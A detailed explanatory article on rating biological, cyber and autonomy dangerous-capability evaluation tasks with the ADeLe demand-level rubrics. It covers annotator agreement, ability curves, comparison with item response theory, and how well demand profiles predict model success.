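# Rating Biological, Cyber and Autonomy Evaluation Tasks by the General Cognitive Demands They Make

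## What does it mean to rate a dangerous-capability task by its cognitive demands?

Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether an AI model could help cause serious harm. AI developers, government institutes and outside evaluators run them on new models, mainly in biology, cyber operations and autonomous action, where a model pursues a goal over many steps without human guidance. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Carter Musheno frames the underlying question as what a model enables a particular actor, or sometimes the model itself, to accomplish. Alignment evaluations instead test whether a model behaves as its developers and users intended.

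A hazardous-domain task is a single test item meant to show whether a model could help cause serious harm, here in biology, cyber operations or autonomous action. Most of these tasks look less dangerous than the name suggests. A biology item might describe an influenza test in which the control sample, which contains no virus, comes back positive, and offer four explanations to choose from. The most common cyber task is the capture-the-flag puzzle, which the model passes by finding a short string of text, the flag, hidden on a practice server with a deliberate weakness. An autonomy task can be an ordinary software job. For example, an agent (a language model equipped with tools and a control program) might spend several hours moving a body of code from one database system to another, and pass if the program still works at the end.

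Evaluators take care that dangerous-capability tasks do not themselves cause harm. The Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 279 questions on laboratory methods and troubleshooting, leaves out explicitly hazardous material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) so treats it as a measure of risk-relevant virology knowledge, not of the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish. Success on a hazardous-domain task is therefore indirect evidence that a model could cause harm, and linking the two requires further argument.

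ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels", describes a task in more detail than naming its subject would. Researchers at Cambridge, Microsoft Research, Valencia and Princeton developed it on ordinary AI benchmarks, such as admission tests and mathematics problems. It rates each task on 18 general scales, including logical reasoning, knowledge of the natural sciences, and awareness of the limits of one's own knowledge. For a virology question or a hacking puzzle, the ratings would show what the task requires, regardless of which person or AI system attempts it.

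### Thresholds, and what a pass rate leaves out

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards, such as tighter control over who may use the model. Musheno explains the idea with the metaphor of a gate and a ladder. The gate is the point at which a specified harm becomes feasible for a specified actor, and the ladder is everything the actor can use to get there: expertise, money, materials, access and staff. A state laboratory already has most of these resources and a novice has very few, so the same model can make the harm feasible for the laboratory while the novice remains far from being able to cause it. On this account, an evaluator needs to know which of an actor's missing resources a model supplies.

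An evaluator usually has only a pass rate to work with. A test might have ten tasks, of which four require specialist facts but hardly any reasoning, four require long chains of inference from facts that any school-leaver knows, and two are easy. If Model A passes the fact-heavy and easy tasks, and Model B passes the inference-heavy and easy ones, both score 60%, but they fail entirely different tasks.

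The two models differ for most purposes that matter here. On an eleventh task that requires specialist facts and little else, A would probably pass and B would probably fail, but the score of 60% supports the same forecast for both. A trained biologist, who already has the facts, would gain more from B, while a clever novice would gain more from A. The score also depends on the mix of tasks as much as on the model. Adding ten more fact-heavy tasks would raise A's score to 80% and lower B's to 30% without any change to either model. An evaluator who had set the danger threshold at 70% would then flag A only because the mix of tasks had changed.

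Real results show the same effect. Microsoft's summary of the research, *ADeLe*, reports that the same model can score above 90% on undemanding tests and below 15% on more demanding ones. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the method, gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, which scored 79.8% on a well-known mathematics competition. That score doesn't distinguish the competition's easy problems from its very hard ones, and it is a poor guide to performance even on other mathematics tests. Zhou and colleagues also object that safety evaluators often write "capability" when they mean performance on a particular set of tasks, and sometimes refer to levels that nobody has defined or scaled.

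*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the alternative with a high jumper. Knowing that she has cleared 85% of her attempts is of little use if nobody recorded the height of the bar, but knowing that she can clear two metres lets us predict what will happen at three. The analogy is simple, as the paper acknowledges, and it has only one dimension, whereas tasks have many.

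### What a demand profile is

A demand level is a rating, from 0 to 5 or more, of how much of one ability or kind of knowledge a task requires. Zero means none, and roughly speaking, fewer people can meet each higher level. The full set of levels for one task is its demand profile, a term also used for the distribution of levels over a whole benchmark. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), a later paper that uses the same scales, defines a task's profile as the cognitive and knowledge requirements that a fully competent solver must satisfy to answer correctly. The profile is thus meant to be a property of the task, and it should not change when a better model comes out.

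A task can rate much higher on one scale than on another. In the Sally-Anne test from child psychology, Sally puts a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the child has to work out where Sally will look. Zhou and colleagues suggest this test may sit at level 4 for modelling other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. A syllogism about which As are Bs and which Bs are Cs may reach level 4 for logical reasoning and level 0 for modelling other minds.

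Most real questions are more mixed in their demands. One medical question in their collection, about a 58-year-old man, is rated level 5 for knowledge of the applied sciences, 4 for the natural sciences, 3 for logical reasoning and for verbal comprehension, 2 for quantitative reasoning, and 0 for spatial reasoning and for modelling other minds. Labelling it a "medical question" would be fair, but wouldn't help much in predicting how a model might fail it.

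These ratings are based on the DeLeAn rubrics, which are written descriptions with example tasks for every level. The rubrics cover 18 scales, and either a person or a language model can apply them. A nineteenth dimension, Unguessability, is separate because it reflects the format of the question rather than an ability the solver needs.

| Group | Scales | What they rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive (11) | Attention and Scan | Finding particular elements in a stream of information |
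| | Verbal Comprehension; Verbal Expression | Understanding ideas; putting them into words |
| | Conceptualisation, Learning and Abstraction | Forming new concepts, drawing analogies, generalising from examples |
| | Identifying Relevant Information; Critical Thinking Processes; Calibrating Knowns and Unknowns | Metacognition: sorting what helps from what does not, steering one's own thinking, recognising what one does not know |
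| | Mind Modelling and Social Cognition | Reasoning about the beliefs, wishes and intentions of others |
| | Logical Reasoning; Quantitative Reasoning | Applying rules to premises; working with numbers |
| | Spatio-physical Reasoning | Spatial relations and physical interactions between objects |
| Knowledge (5) | Natural Sciences; Applied Sciences; Formal Sciences; Social Sciences; Customary Everyday Knowledge | How much a solver must know of each field |
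| Extraneous (2) | Atypicality | How unlikely it is that the task has appeared in public sources |
| | Volume | How long a competent human would need, on a logarithmic scale |
| Not a demand | Unguessability | The chance, in per cent, of failing by guessing: 75 for a question with four options |

The last three rows cover factors that change a pass rate without changing the thinking a task requires. A model may have seen a question in its training data and remember the answer, which makes it look more capable than it is. Length makes a model look less capable than it is. Ten simple additions marked as a single item are harder to get entirely right than one, although the arithmetic is no more advanced. Both effects are likely to matter for hazardous-domain tasks, which range from short multiple-choice questions to jobs that take an agent hours.

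The knowledge scales are coarse by design. The natural sciences scale covers virology along with astronomy and ecology. The formal sciences scale covers both computer science and pure mathematics, so a question about network security can get the same rating as one about number theory.

One can compare a task's demand profile with a model's ability profile, which estimates the model's level on the same scales from the tasks it passes and fails. Zhou and colleagues give a toy example with four scales, in which a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 and a task has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model's abilities are well above the task's demands on average, but the second demand exceeds the second ability by two levels, so the model is predicted to fail, and that gap explains why. The comparison also shows what would change the outcome. If the second scale were knowledge, a user who could supply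 the missing facts might turn the failure into a success, which is relevant to assessing misuse.

### Where the scales came from

Psychologists have classified human abilities for about a century. Louis Thurstone proposed a list of "primary mental abilities" in the 1930s, and the later Cattell-Horn-Carroll model arranged abilities in a hierarchy, with general intelligence at the top and narrow skills at the bottom. Both are based on people's test results. A taxonomy for machines cannot use such data in the same way, because the population of AI systems changes from year to year.

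José Hernández-Orallo has spent much of his career working on measures that would suit humans, animals and machines. In 2019, he and Karina Vold published a list of 14 cognitive abilities that combined taxonomies of human abilities with the research areas of animal cognition and AI. *Measuring the occupational impact of AI* (Tolan, Pesole and colleagues, 2021), which Hernández-Orallo co-wrote, used these abilities to link 59 kinds of work task to 328 AI benchmarks and so assess which jobs AI was likely to affect. The study's main test for keeping two abilities separate was whether a system could conceivably master one while failing at the other.

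Their ratings were yes or no. Six annotators marked each ability that a work task required, and an ability counted if at least two of them marked it. Calculating prices or budgets needed only quantitative and logical reasoning. Resolving conflicts and negotiating needed seven abilities, and standing needed none. Yes-or-no ratings are enough for comparing occupations, but they cannot distinguish a school arithmetic problem from an olympiad proof, since both need quantitative reasoning.

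ADeLe replaced the yes-or-no ratings with levels. It kept the seven broad abilities that made sense for systems working in text and split some of them to produce the 11 cognitive scales. It also added the knowledge scales. Tolan and colleagues had left knowledge out because they did not consider it a suitable property of AI. That view now looks mistaken, and a set of scales without knowledge would be of little use for hazardous-domain tasks, where specialist knowledge is often what worries evaluators.

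The selection left out other abilities, including memory and "planning, sequential decision-making and acting". This matters little for a multiple-choice question, but it may be a serious omission for an agent that has to keep to a plan for hours. Prunty and colleagues, some of whom are also on the ADeLe team, used the same rubric method with a different set of 18 capabilities, which has separate families for memory and executive control.

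The work appeared in Nature on 1 April 2026, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026). By then the method had 16,108 rated questions. The project's page, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0*, lists the 20 benchmarks they came from: law-school and college admission tests, chemistry, medical calculations, olympiad mathematics, and puzzles about dates and about liars. None is a dangerous-capability test. In the supplement to the Nature version of *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) describe their paper as purely about capabilities and leave adding "safety" demands to future work. Using the method on hazardous tasks therefore needs evidence beyond its results on exam questions.

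### Two questions

That evidence has to show both whether the ratings describe what makes a hazardous task hard and whether they predict which tasks a given model will pass. Ratings that do one of these may not do the other.

Accurate ratings of a task's demands may not predict whether a model will pass it. Suppose every question in a virology test requires level 5 knowledge of the natural sciences and level 3 logical reasoning. A biologist would agree with those ratings, but they wouldn't help predict which questions a model will pass, because every question has the same profile. A model can also fail a task whose demands it could have met because it refuses to answer, as can an agent whose tools break.

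Ratings can also predict results without describing what makes a task hard. If the longer puzzles in a cyber set happen to be the harder ones, a predictor given all 18 ratings would do well by relying on Volume, even if the reasoning ratings were noise. Zhou and colleagues trained a language model to predict results from the text of the questions alone, without ratings. On familiar kinds of questions, it distinguished passes from failures about as well as the demand levels did, but its predictions didn't show why any question was hard.

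The two questions call for different checks. For the first, people who know the domain can rate tasks independently and compare their levels with those a language model assigns. The second requires a model's results on tasks that were not used to fit the predictor. The checks are somewhat related. Zhou and colleagues hold that the levels have no ground truth and that human raters are no gold standard, so they count predictive success as part of the case for a rubric. It is only part of the case. An opaque predictor that works may be enough for a regulator who wants to know whether a model is likely to pass the next task, but not for one who wants to know which level of the rubric the model reaches.

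## How does a rubric turn a task into a profile and a model's results into abilities?

ADeLe has two procedures that evaluators can run separately. To rate a task, a language model reads it alongside each of the 18 rubrics and assigns a demand level on each scale. To rate an AI model, evaluators run it on the 16,108 rated questions and find, for each scale, the level at which it begins to fail more often than it passes.

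### From a rubric to a demand level

Each DeLeAn rubric defines the ability or kind of knowledge it covers, then describes six levels (none, very low, low, intermediate, high and very high) and gives three example tasks for each.

A profile is only useful if level 4 on one scale is about as demanding as level 4 on another. To make levels comparable, Zhou and colleagues tie them to the share of people who could solve a task. As a rule of thumb, one person in 10 can solve a level 2 task, one in 100 can solve a level 3 task, and so on. More exactly, the level depends on how large a group must be to have a 95% chance that at least one member answers correctly. (The preprint assigns the "highest" level that meets this condition, but this must be a mistake for "lowest", since higher levels correspond to larger groups, which would also meet it.) If a share p of people can solve the task, a group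 of n contains at least one solver with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For large groups, this probability reaches 95% when p is about 3/n, which gives the shares below.

| Level | Name | Group size | Smallest share of people who can solve it | Rough schooling, for the knowledge scales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 1 | 95% | – |
| 1 | Very low | 10 | 26% | Elementary school |
| 2 | Low | 100 | 3% | Middle school |
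| 3 | Intermediate | 1,000 | 0.3% | High school |
| 4 | High | 10,000 | 0.03% | Undergraduate study |
| 5+ | Very high | 100,000 | 0.003% at level 5 | Graduate study |

These shares guided the writing of the rubrics and do not come from tests on large groups. They are also hard to reconcile with the schooling column, since far more than 3% of adults have finished high school. Zhou and colleagues attribute this mismatch to specialisation, because people who study further also study narrower subjects. The levels are best read as an ordering with roughly even steps.

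The following questions illustrate the levels. GPT-4o, the OpenAI model that did the rating, agreed with human raters on each of them. On Quantitative Reasoning, a level 3 question gives the lengths of a triangle's three sides and asks for the distance between its centroid and that of its mirror image. A level 5 question asks whether a polynomial can pick out exactly the whole numbers that are not perfect squares. Critical Thinking Processes is a metacognition scale that runs "from simple recall to high-level critical thinking". One of its level 2 questions divides a rectangle into four smaller ones whose perimeters total 24 and asks for the sum of the original width and length. The solver has to notice that the positions of the cuts don't matter.

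The knowledge scales match the schooling column fairly well in these examples. Working out the length of a picture after a proportional enlargement is level 2 on the formal sciences scale, while choosing among ten manual therapies for a patient whose breast cancer has spread to the bone is level 5 on the applied sciences scale.

Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-4o one rubric and one task at a time. They instructed it to reason step by step about how much of the ability the task demands, and to finish with a rating, a whole number from 0 to 5. They did this for every pairing of rubric and task, which produced 289,944 ratings. None of the ratings used test-takers' results.

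They dropped the 0.9% of questions for which GPT-4o returned no usable rating, in some cases because OpenAI's moderation filter had flagged the question. That loss is small for a collection of exam questions and puzzles, but a set of tasks from hazardous domains could lose many more, and the most worrying tasks would probably be the most likely to go. An evaluator would then need human raters or an annotating model without the filter.

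### How closely the raters agree

Five of the paper's authors rated a sample of tasks by hand. For each of the 18 scales, the team drew 50 tasks, with at least three from every level, and three raters scored each task independently. They resolved differences using the Delphi method, a structured way of reaching consensus. The raters discussed any task whose ratings differed by two or more levels and took the majority rating for the rest. The team then compared GPT-4o's ratings with the 900 final human ratings.

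In the preprint, the average match between GPT-4o and the consensus is 0.86, but this figure is labelled a Spearman correlation in one place and an r_WG index in others. Zhou and colleagues list the same figures, scale by scale, as r_WG in the supplement to the Nature version, so r_WG is the correct label. Spearman correlation compares only the order of the ratings, so an annotator who rated every task exactly one level too high would still score a perfect 1. The r_WG index measures how close the ratings are. It is 1 minus the variance of the ratings divided by the variance that random ratings would have. Researchers generally regard anything above 0.7 as good agreement.

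| Scale | Three humans, before consensus | GPT-4o and consensus | DeepSeek-V3 and consensus | Llama-3.1-8B and consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention and Scan | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Verbal Comprehension | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Verbal Expression | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| Conceptualisation, Learning and Abstraction | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Identifying Relevant Information | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
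| Critical Thinking Processes | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Calibrating Knowns and Unknowns | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Mind Modelling and Social Cognition | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Logical Reasoning | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Quantitative Reasoning | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Spatio-physical Reasoning | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Applied Sciences | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
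| Customary Everyday Knowledge | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| Formal Sciences | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Natural Sciences | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Social Sciences | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Atypicality | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Volume | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Average | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.77 |

An index of 0.86 still allows for frequent disagreement. With six levels, random ratings have a variance of about 2.9. Under the usual formula, two ratings one level apart then score 0.83, and two ratings two levels apart score 0.31. GPT-4o would average 0.86 if it matched the consensus on half the tasks, missed by one level on 40% and missed by two levels on 10%. A task rated 4 could therefore easily be a 3 or a 5. Averages over hundreds of tasks are more reliable, as long as the errors cancel out.

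Zhou and colleagues found no task in the sample that GPT-4o rated two or more levels below the consensus, but they give five that it rated at least two levels above, so the largest errors did not cancel out. For example, humans rated a textbook question about the results of fertilisation 0 for applied sciences, while GPT-4o rated it 4. Overrated tasks make any model tested on them look more able, because passing an easy question earns it credit at level 4 and failing one counts little against it.

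The choice of annotator matters more on some scales than on others. For the last two columns of the table, Zhou and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, and with Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller one from Meta. (They give Llama's average as 0.74, but its 18 figures average 0.77.) All three annotators did well on the natural sciences. On the formal sciences, which include computer science, DeepSeek-V3 fell to 0.67 and Llama to 0.54, so using a different model to rate cyber tasks may give less reliable ratings.

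GPT-4o's ratings also weren't fully consistent. When Zhou and colleagues shuffled the answer options of 200 multiple-choice questions, which shouldn't change the questions' demands, the agreement index between its old and new ratings was 0.92.

A model might also misjudge the questions it can't answer. Zhou and colleagues checked whether GPT-4o's disagreements with the humans correlated with its wrong answers. They report an average correlation of −0.06, which they take as little or no association. But that average combines positive and negative values, and three of the five knowledge scales show some sign of the problem, with correlations of 0.38 for applied sciences, 0.29 for social sciences and 0.27 for natural sciences. These figures are uncertain because each scale had 50 tasks.

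The human ratings also have limits. The five raters were AI researchers who had helped to develop the method, and the preprint attributes their disagreements partly to gaps in their knowledge, tiredness and unfamiliar English words. These problems don't invalidate the ratings for exam questions. But for a task about virus culture or memory corruption, agreement with these raters would be weak evidence that a level is right, and specialists would have to repeat the rating.

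### From test results to an ability

To profile an AI model, evaluators first run it on the whole battery. Zhou and colleagues tested 15 models, from Babbage-002, an early OpenAI model that answered 10% of the questions correctly, to o1, which answered 84%. GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded the answers, and the team kept only questions on which the two graders agreed. Of 100 gradings checked by hand, 98 were correct.

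The evaluators can't measure the pass rate for every combination of demands, which would be ideal, because six levels on each of 19 dimensions make more than 600 trillion combinations. They also can't rely only on "pure" tasks, which make a demand on one scale and none on the others, because hardly any exist.

As a compromise, Zhou and colleagues use what they call dominant slices. For each level of a scale, they keep only the tasks on which no other demand is rated higher. The medical question about the 58-year-old man, for example, is rated 2 for Identifying Relevant Information but doesn't count towards that scale, because a model that fails it has probably failed for lack of medical knowledge. It counts only towards the applied sciences scale, where it is rated 5, higher than on any other. The applied sciences slice contains about 7,000 tasks, but the slices for verbal expression and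 for modelling other minds contain only about 300 each.

The next step is to plot the model's pass rate at each level and fit a falling S-shaped curve, called a characteristic curve. The model's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%. The curve is a logistic function, so it becomes a straight line when each pass rate p is converted into log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). Suppose a model passes 60% of the level 4 tasks in a slice and 30% of the level 5 tasks. A pass rate of 60% has log-odds of 0.41, 30% has −0.85, and 50% has 0. The line falls by about 1.25 between the two levels and reaches 0 after falling 0.41, about a third of the way along, so the model's ability is about 4.3.

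Llama-3.1-405B, Meta's largest model in the study, happens to have the same ability of 4.3 for natural sciences. Zhou and colleagues stress that a model with this ability passes only half the tasks at level 4.3, more of them at level 3 and fewer at level 5, so it still fails some easier tasks. If one success in ten attempts is enough to cause harm, a safety evaluator may care more about the level at which the model passes 10% of tasks, which is about 6.1 in the invented example.

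The actual fit uses all the levels at once. Levels with at least 100 tasks get equal weight, so that those with the most tasks don't dominate, and levels with fewer than 100 get less. The fit also includes an artificial point, an assumed pass rate of zero at level 20, which carries half the total weight and guarantees that the curve eventually falls.

Ability estimates for strong models depend on that assumption, because these models still pass most tasks at the top of the scale and the curve crosses 50% somewhere beyond it. If a model passes 90% of tasks at level 4 and 85% at level 5, a straight line through the two log-odds puts its ability at 8.8. If it had passed 87% at level 5 instead, the line would put it at 11.4. The point at level 20 reduces such swings, but it is a guess about tasks that nobody has written. An ability far above 5 shows that the battery is too easy for the model,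 but the exact number means little.

Ability scores can be too high for weak models. For the published profiles, the team computed ability as the area under the curve, which nearly equals the level at which the model passes half its tasks when the curve starts close to 100%. But Zhou and colleagues note that weak models often start much lower because they fail to follow even simple instructions, and the two measures can then differ. For example, a shallow curve that starts at 57% and crosses 50% at level 1 has an area of about 3, so the profile would overstate the level at which the model passes half its tasks. Evaluators who compare a small open model with a threshold should read the curve itself.

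The curves can explain results that look contradictory. OlymMATH, a set of olympiad-style problems, has an easy half and a hard half. A 14-billion-parameter model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 scored 61.8% on the easy half and 13.3% on the hard half. Most of the easy problems have reasoning demands around level 3, and most of the hard ones are at level 4, where this model's curve is steepest. Much weaker or much stronger models may lose fewer than ten percentage points between the halves.

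The same mechanism can make progress look sudden. If the tasks in a test cluster around one level, a modest gain in ability can move a new model past that level and sharply raise its pass rate. Zhou and colleagues suggest that so-called emergent capabilities often arise this way. A jump in the pass rate on a test of hazardous capabilities would still matter, but the curve would show how small the gain in ability was and how close the previous model had been to that level.

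The profiles also differ between models in plausible ways, which would be unlikely if the method produced arbitrary numbers. Zhou and colleagues found that abilities on the knowledge scales depended mostly on a model's size. Models trained to reason at length before answering did better on logical and quantitative reasoning, identifying relevant information, and modelling other minds.

### How item response theory differs

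Psychologists have long fitted similar curves to exam results. In item response theory, a family of statistical models, they estimate the difficulty of the questions from the test results, together with the abilities of the people who took the test. The common two-parameter version gives the chance that a person passes a question as

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the person's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a, the discrimination, is how sharply the question separates stronger from weaker test-takers. A program finds all the values at once from a table of passes and failures.

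Only the difference between ability and difficulty enters the formula, so adding the same number to every θ and every b changes no prediction. Analysts therefore have to choose the zero point, and they often set it at the average ability of the test-takers. Suppose three AI models have abilities of −1, 0 and 1 on such a scale, and a new model with an ability of 3 is added. The average rises by 0.75, so after a new fit the old models have abilities of −1.75, −0.75 and 0.25, although they haven't changed. This matters little with schoolchildren, whose abilities are distributed much the same from year to year, but AI models change too quickly for the shifts to be ignored. Zhou and colleagues point to two studies that applied a related technique, factor analysis, to language models. Burnell and colleagues found three underlying factors, and Ilić and Gignac later found only one, most likely because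 the two studies sampled different models.

ADeLe uses the same kind of curve but takes the difficulty from the rubric:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(A − d)))

Here d is the demand level, which the annotator set before any model attempted the task. The fit estimates only the model's ability A and the steepness k of its curve, and it uses no other model's results. Adding a new model therefore can't change the estimates for earlier ones.

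The number of tasks at each level also has little effect on the ability, though it can change an overall pass rate, like those of Models A and B in the previous section. Llama-3.1-405B passed 62% of the 3,785 tasks in the natural sciences slice. Zhou and colleagues point out that if someone copied the 699 hardest tasks 500 times, the model's average would fall below 40%, but its ability would stay at 4.3 because its pass rate at each level would not change.

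ADeLe can also rate a task that nobody has attempted, whereas standard item response theory can't assign a question a difficulty until people have answered it. An older variant, the linear logistic test model, avoids this limit by calculating difficulty as a weighted sum of a question's demands. But it gives each test-taker only a single ability, so it can't produce a profile of abilities.

Because ADeLe's levels are stable, test results can't correct a wrong one. In item response theory, a supposedly hard question's estimated difficulty falls if every test-taker passes it, whereas in ADeLe the level stays where the annotator put it. For example, both GPT-4o and the human raters put the question about manual therapy at level 5, and GPT-4o then answered it correctly. Zhou and colleagues accept that in such cases both ratings may be wrong, or something outside the 18 scales may be at work.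 Analysts can also keep an item-response scale steady by reusing questions of known difficulty, so ADeLe's stronger advantage is that it can handle new tasks, for which the levels depend entirely on the annotator.

### What the calculation gets wrong

An ability estimate depends on which demands occur together in the battery, though not on other models. A dominant slice leaves out tasks on which another demand is higher but keeps those on which another demand is equally high. A task that needs only level 4 knowledge and a task that needs level 4 on five scales, including knowledge, therefore both count as level 4 knowledge tasks. If a model has an 80% chance of meeting each level 4 demand, and the chances are independent, it will pass the first task 80% of the time and the second only 33% of the time. A failure on the second also lowers the model's curve on all five scales, even if only one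 demand caused it.

This affects uneven models most. Suppose a model has a graduate's knowledge of biology but is weak at logical reasoning. Half of the level 4 biology tasks in its slice need little reasoning, and it passes 90% of them. The other half also need level 4 reasoning, and it passes 20% of those. Its combined pass rate of 55% puts its knowledge only just above level 4, but tasks that tested knowledge alone would have put it much higher. This error is dangerous when assessing misuse, because the profile would understate how much the model could help a clever novice who can do the reasoning and needs only the facts.

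Zhou and colleagues concede that the slices make the estimates depend on correlations in the battery, and that this may distort the estimates more when tasks are less pure. They have some evidence that the effect is tolerable. They built a smaller battery, ADeLe-Light, by randomly removing 90% of the tasks whose profiles closely resembled those of their neighbours, and the remaining 6,179 tasks gave similar ability profiles for all 15 models. However, this thinned out common combinations of demands without adding new ones, and hazardous-domain tasks may well combine demands in ways that exam questions rarely do.

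The supplement's simple formula for turning a profile into a forecast has another flaw. For each scale, it subtracts the demand from the ability and converts the difference into a probability with a logistic function, so an ability two levels above the demand gives 0.88 and one two levels below gives 0.12. It then averages the 18 results, together with the chance of guessing correctly, so a strength on one scale can make up for a weakness on another.

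In the toy example from the previous section, the abilities are 1, 2, 4 and 2 and the demands are 0, 4, 1 and 0. Zhou and colleagues predict failure because the second ability is two levels below the demand. The four probabilities are 0.73, 0.12, 0.95 and 0.88. Their ordinary mean is 0.67, and their geometric mean, which gives more weight to low values, is 0.52. The setting that worked best in Zhou and colleagues' tests lies between these two and gives 0.57. Leaving guessing aside, all three versions of the formula make success more likely than failure, contrary to the prediction.

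The more scales there are, the less a single weakness lowers the geometric mean. If a model is two levels above the demand on 17 scales and two levels below on one, the mean is 0.79. On some tasks, a strength can make up for a weakness. The supplement gives the example of recognising a person by voice when the face is unclear. But good arithmetic can't make up for lacking an essential fact about a virus. A predictor trained on past results can learn that one large gap is enough to cause failure, and Zhou and colleagues recommend such a predictor for forecasts.

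The logistic curves they fit also don't support their claim that the scale is a ratio scale, like length or weight, on which level 6 is twice as demanding as level 3. They explain this as the log-odds of success halving when the level doubles, but on those curves the log-odds fall by the same amount with every level. An evaluator can reasonably say that one model's ability is a level higher than another's, but not that the model is twice as capable.

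### Why keep 18 correlated scales?

Many of the demands are correlated. Conceptualisation, Learning and Abstraction is the most central. It correlates strongly with metacognition and logical reasoning, and two of its correlations are above 0.8. Atypicality and Volume also correlate strongly with other demands. These correlations could mean that the 18 scales measure only a few distinct things.

Zhou and colleagues' main reply is that correlation in one collection of tasks doesn't make two scales redundant. They call two scales redundant only if nobody could construct a task that is high on one and low on the other, and such tasks can exist even when the correlation is 0.8. They also picked their questions at random from popular benchmarks, whose designers seldom try to separate demands, so the correlations partly reflect how people write exams.

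Zhou and colleagues also argue that they have enough data, in principle, to estimate many more dimensions than psychologists usually do. Psychologists usually need only a few dimensions to describe people, because human abilities correlate strongly and a typical test is short. With 50 questions, one odd item can distort the result. Zhou and colleagues have more than 16,000 results for each model.

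Dropping scales would also be risky, because different scales matter for different models. Logical reasoning was among the five most useful scales for predicting the results of the OpenAI and Llama models, but outside the top ten for the small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Knowledge of the natural sciences ranked fourth for those small models and outside the top ten for the other two families. A shorter list based on OpenAI's models would have left out knowledge of the natural sciences, which is the scale that matters most for biology.

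These replies justify keeping the 18 definitions, but they don't show that the battery can measure 18 separate abilities. If nearly every task with a high demand for abstraction also has a high demand for logic, the two curves are based on largely the same tasks, and the two estimates will move together whatever the model's actual abilities. The agreement figures don't resolve this, because the raters applied each rubric to its own sample of 50 tasks and were never tested on telling neighbouring scales apart. Tasks that are high on one scale and low on the other would help, and Zhou and colleagues want future versions of the battery to select for them. Evaluators who write their own hazardous-domain tasks could include such tasks from the start, for instance by pairing virology questions that need rare facts and little inference with others that need long inference from common facts.

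## How well do demand profiles predict success, and what must hold for that to carry over to hazardous tasks?

To test whether demand levels predict results, Zhou and colleagues built an assessor for each of their 15 models. An assessor is a separate predictor that estimates the probability that a given model will pass a given question. These assessors receive the question's 18 demand levels and its Unguessability, but not its wording.

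Each assessor is a random forest, a large collection of decision trees. Each tree sorts questions with a series of tests, such as whether a question's demand for logical reasoning is above level 3, and the forest averages the trees' estimates. Training and testing an assessor takes about four seconds on a laptop processor.

Zhou and colleagues compared these forests with two kinds of assessor that use the wording of the questions. The first represents each word as an embedding, a list of numbers that reflects which words usually appear near it. It averages the embeddings for a question and passes the result to a random forest. The second is Llama-3.1-8B, which the team fine-tuned (trained further) to predict success from the full text. The fine-tuning took about 300 hours on a graphics processor.

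The 16,108 questions fall into 63 sets, which the paper calls tasks. The biology questions in MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge benchmark, form one such set. Zhou and colleagues tested the assessors in three ways:

- **Known tasks:** the assessor trains on nine-tenths of the questions and forecasts the rest, so it has usually seen others from the same set.
- **Unseen tasks:** it forecasts sets that were entirely absent from its training data.
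- **Unseen benchmarks:** it forecasts whole benchmarks that were absent.

### Ranking and calibration

The experiment scores each assessor's predictions in two ways. AUROC is the chance that the assessor gives a randomly chosen passed question a higher probability of success than a randomly chosen failed one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Calibration error is the average gap between the forecast and actual pass rates, which Zhou and colleagues calculated by sorting the forecasts into ten bands and comparing the average forecast in each band with the actual pass rate.

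The table combines figures from Zhou and colleagues' preprint. They are averages over the 15 models, in which more accurate models count for more.

| Assessor | Measure | Known tasks | Unseen tasks | Unseen benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand levels | AUROC | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| | Calibration error | 0.011 | 0.022 | 0.037 |
| Word embeddings | AUROC | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |
| | Calibration error | 0.032 | 0.047 | 0.114 |
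| Fine-tuned Llama | AUROC | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |
| | Calibration error | 0.043 | 0.075 | 0.121 |

On known tasks, the demand levels rank questions no better than the fine-tuned model does, and on unseen tasks they rank them better by only 0.022. The difference in calibration is much larger on unseen tasks, where forecasts from the demand levels are off by about 2 percentage points and those from the fine-tuned model by 7.5.

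Better calibration is useful to a safety evaluator, who needs to know whether a model's chance of success is 10% or 40%. But poor calibration is easier to fix than poor ranking. With a few hundred results from the new tasks, an evaluator could rescale the fine-tuned model's overconfident forecasts without changing their order. The paper describes no such adjustment, so its comparison may overstate the advantage of using demand levels.

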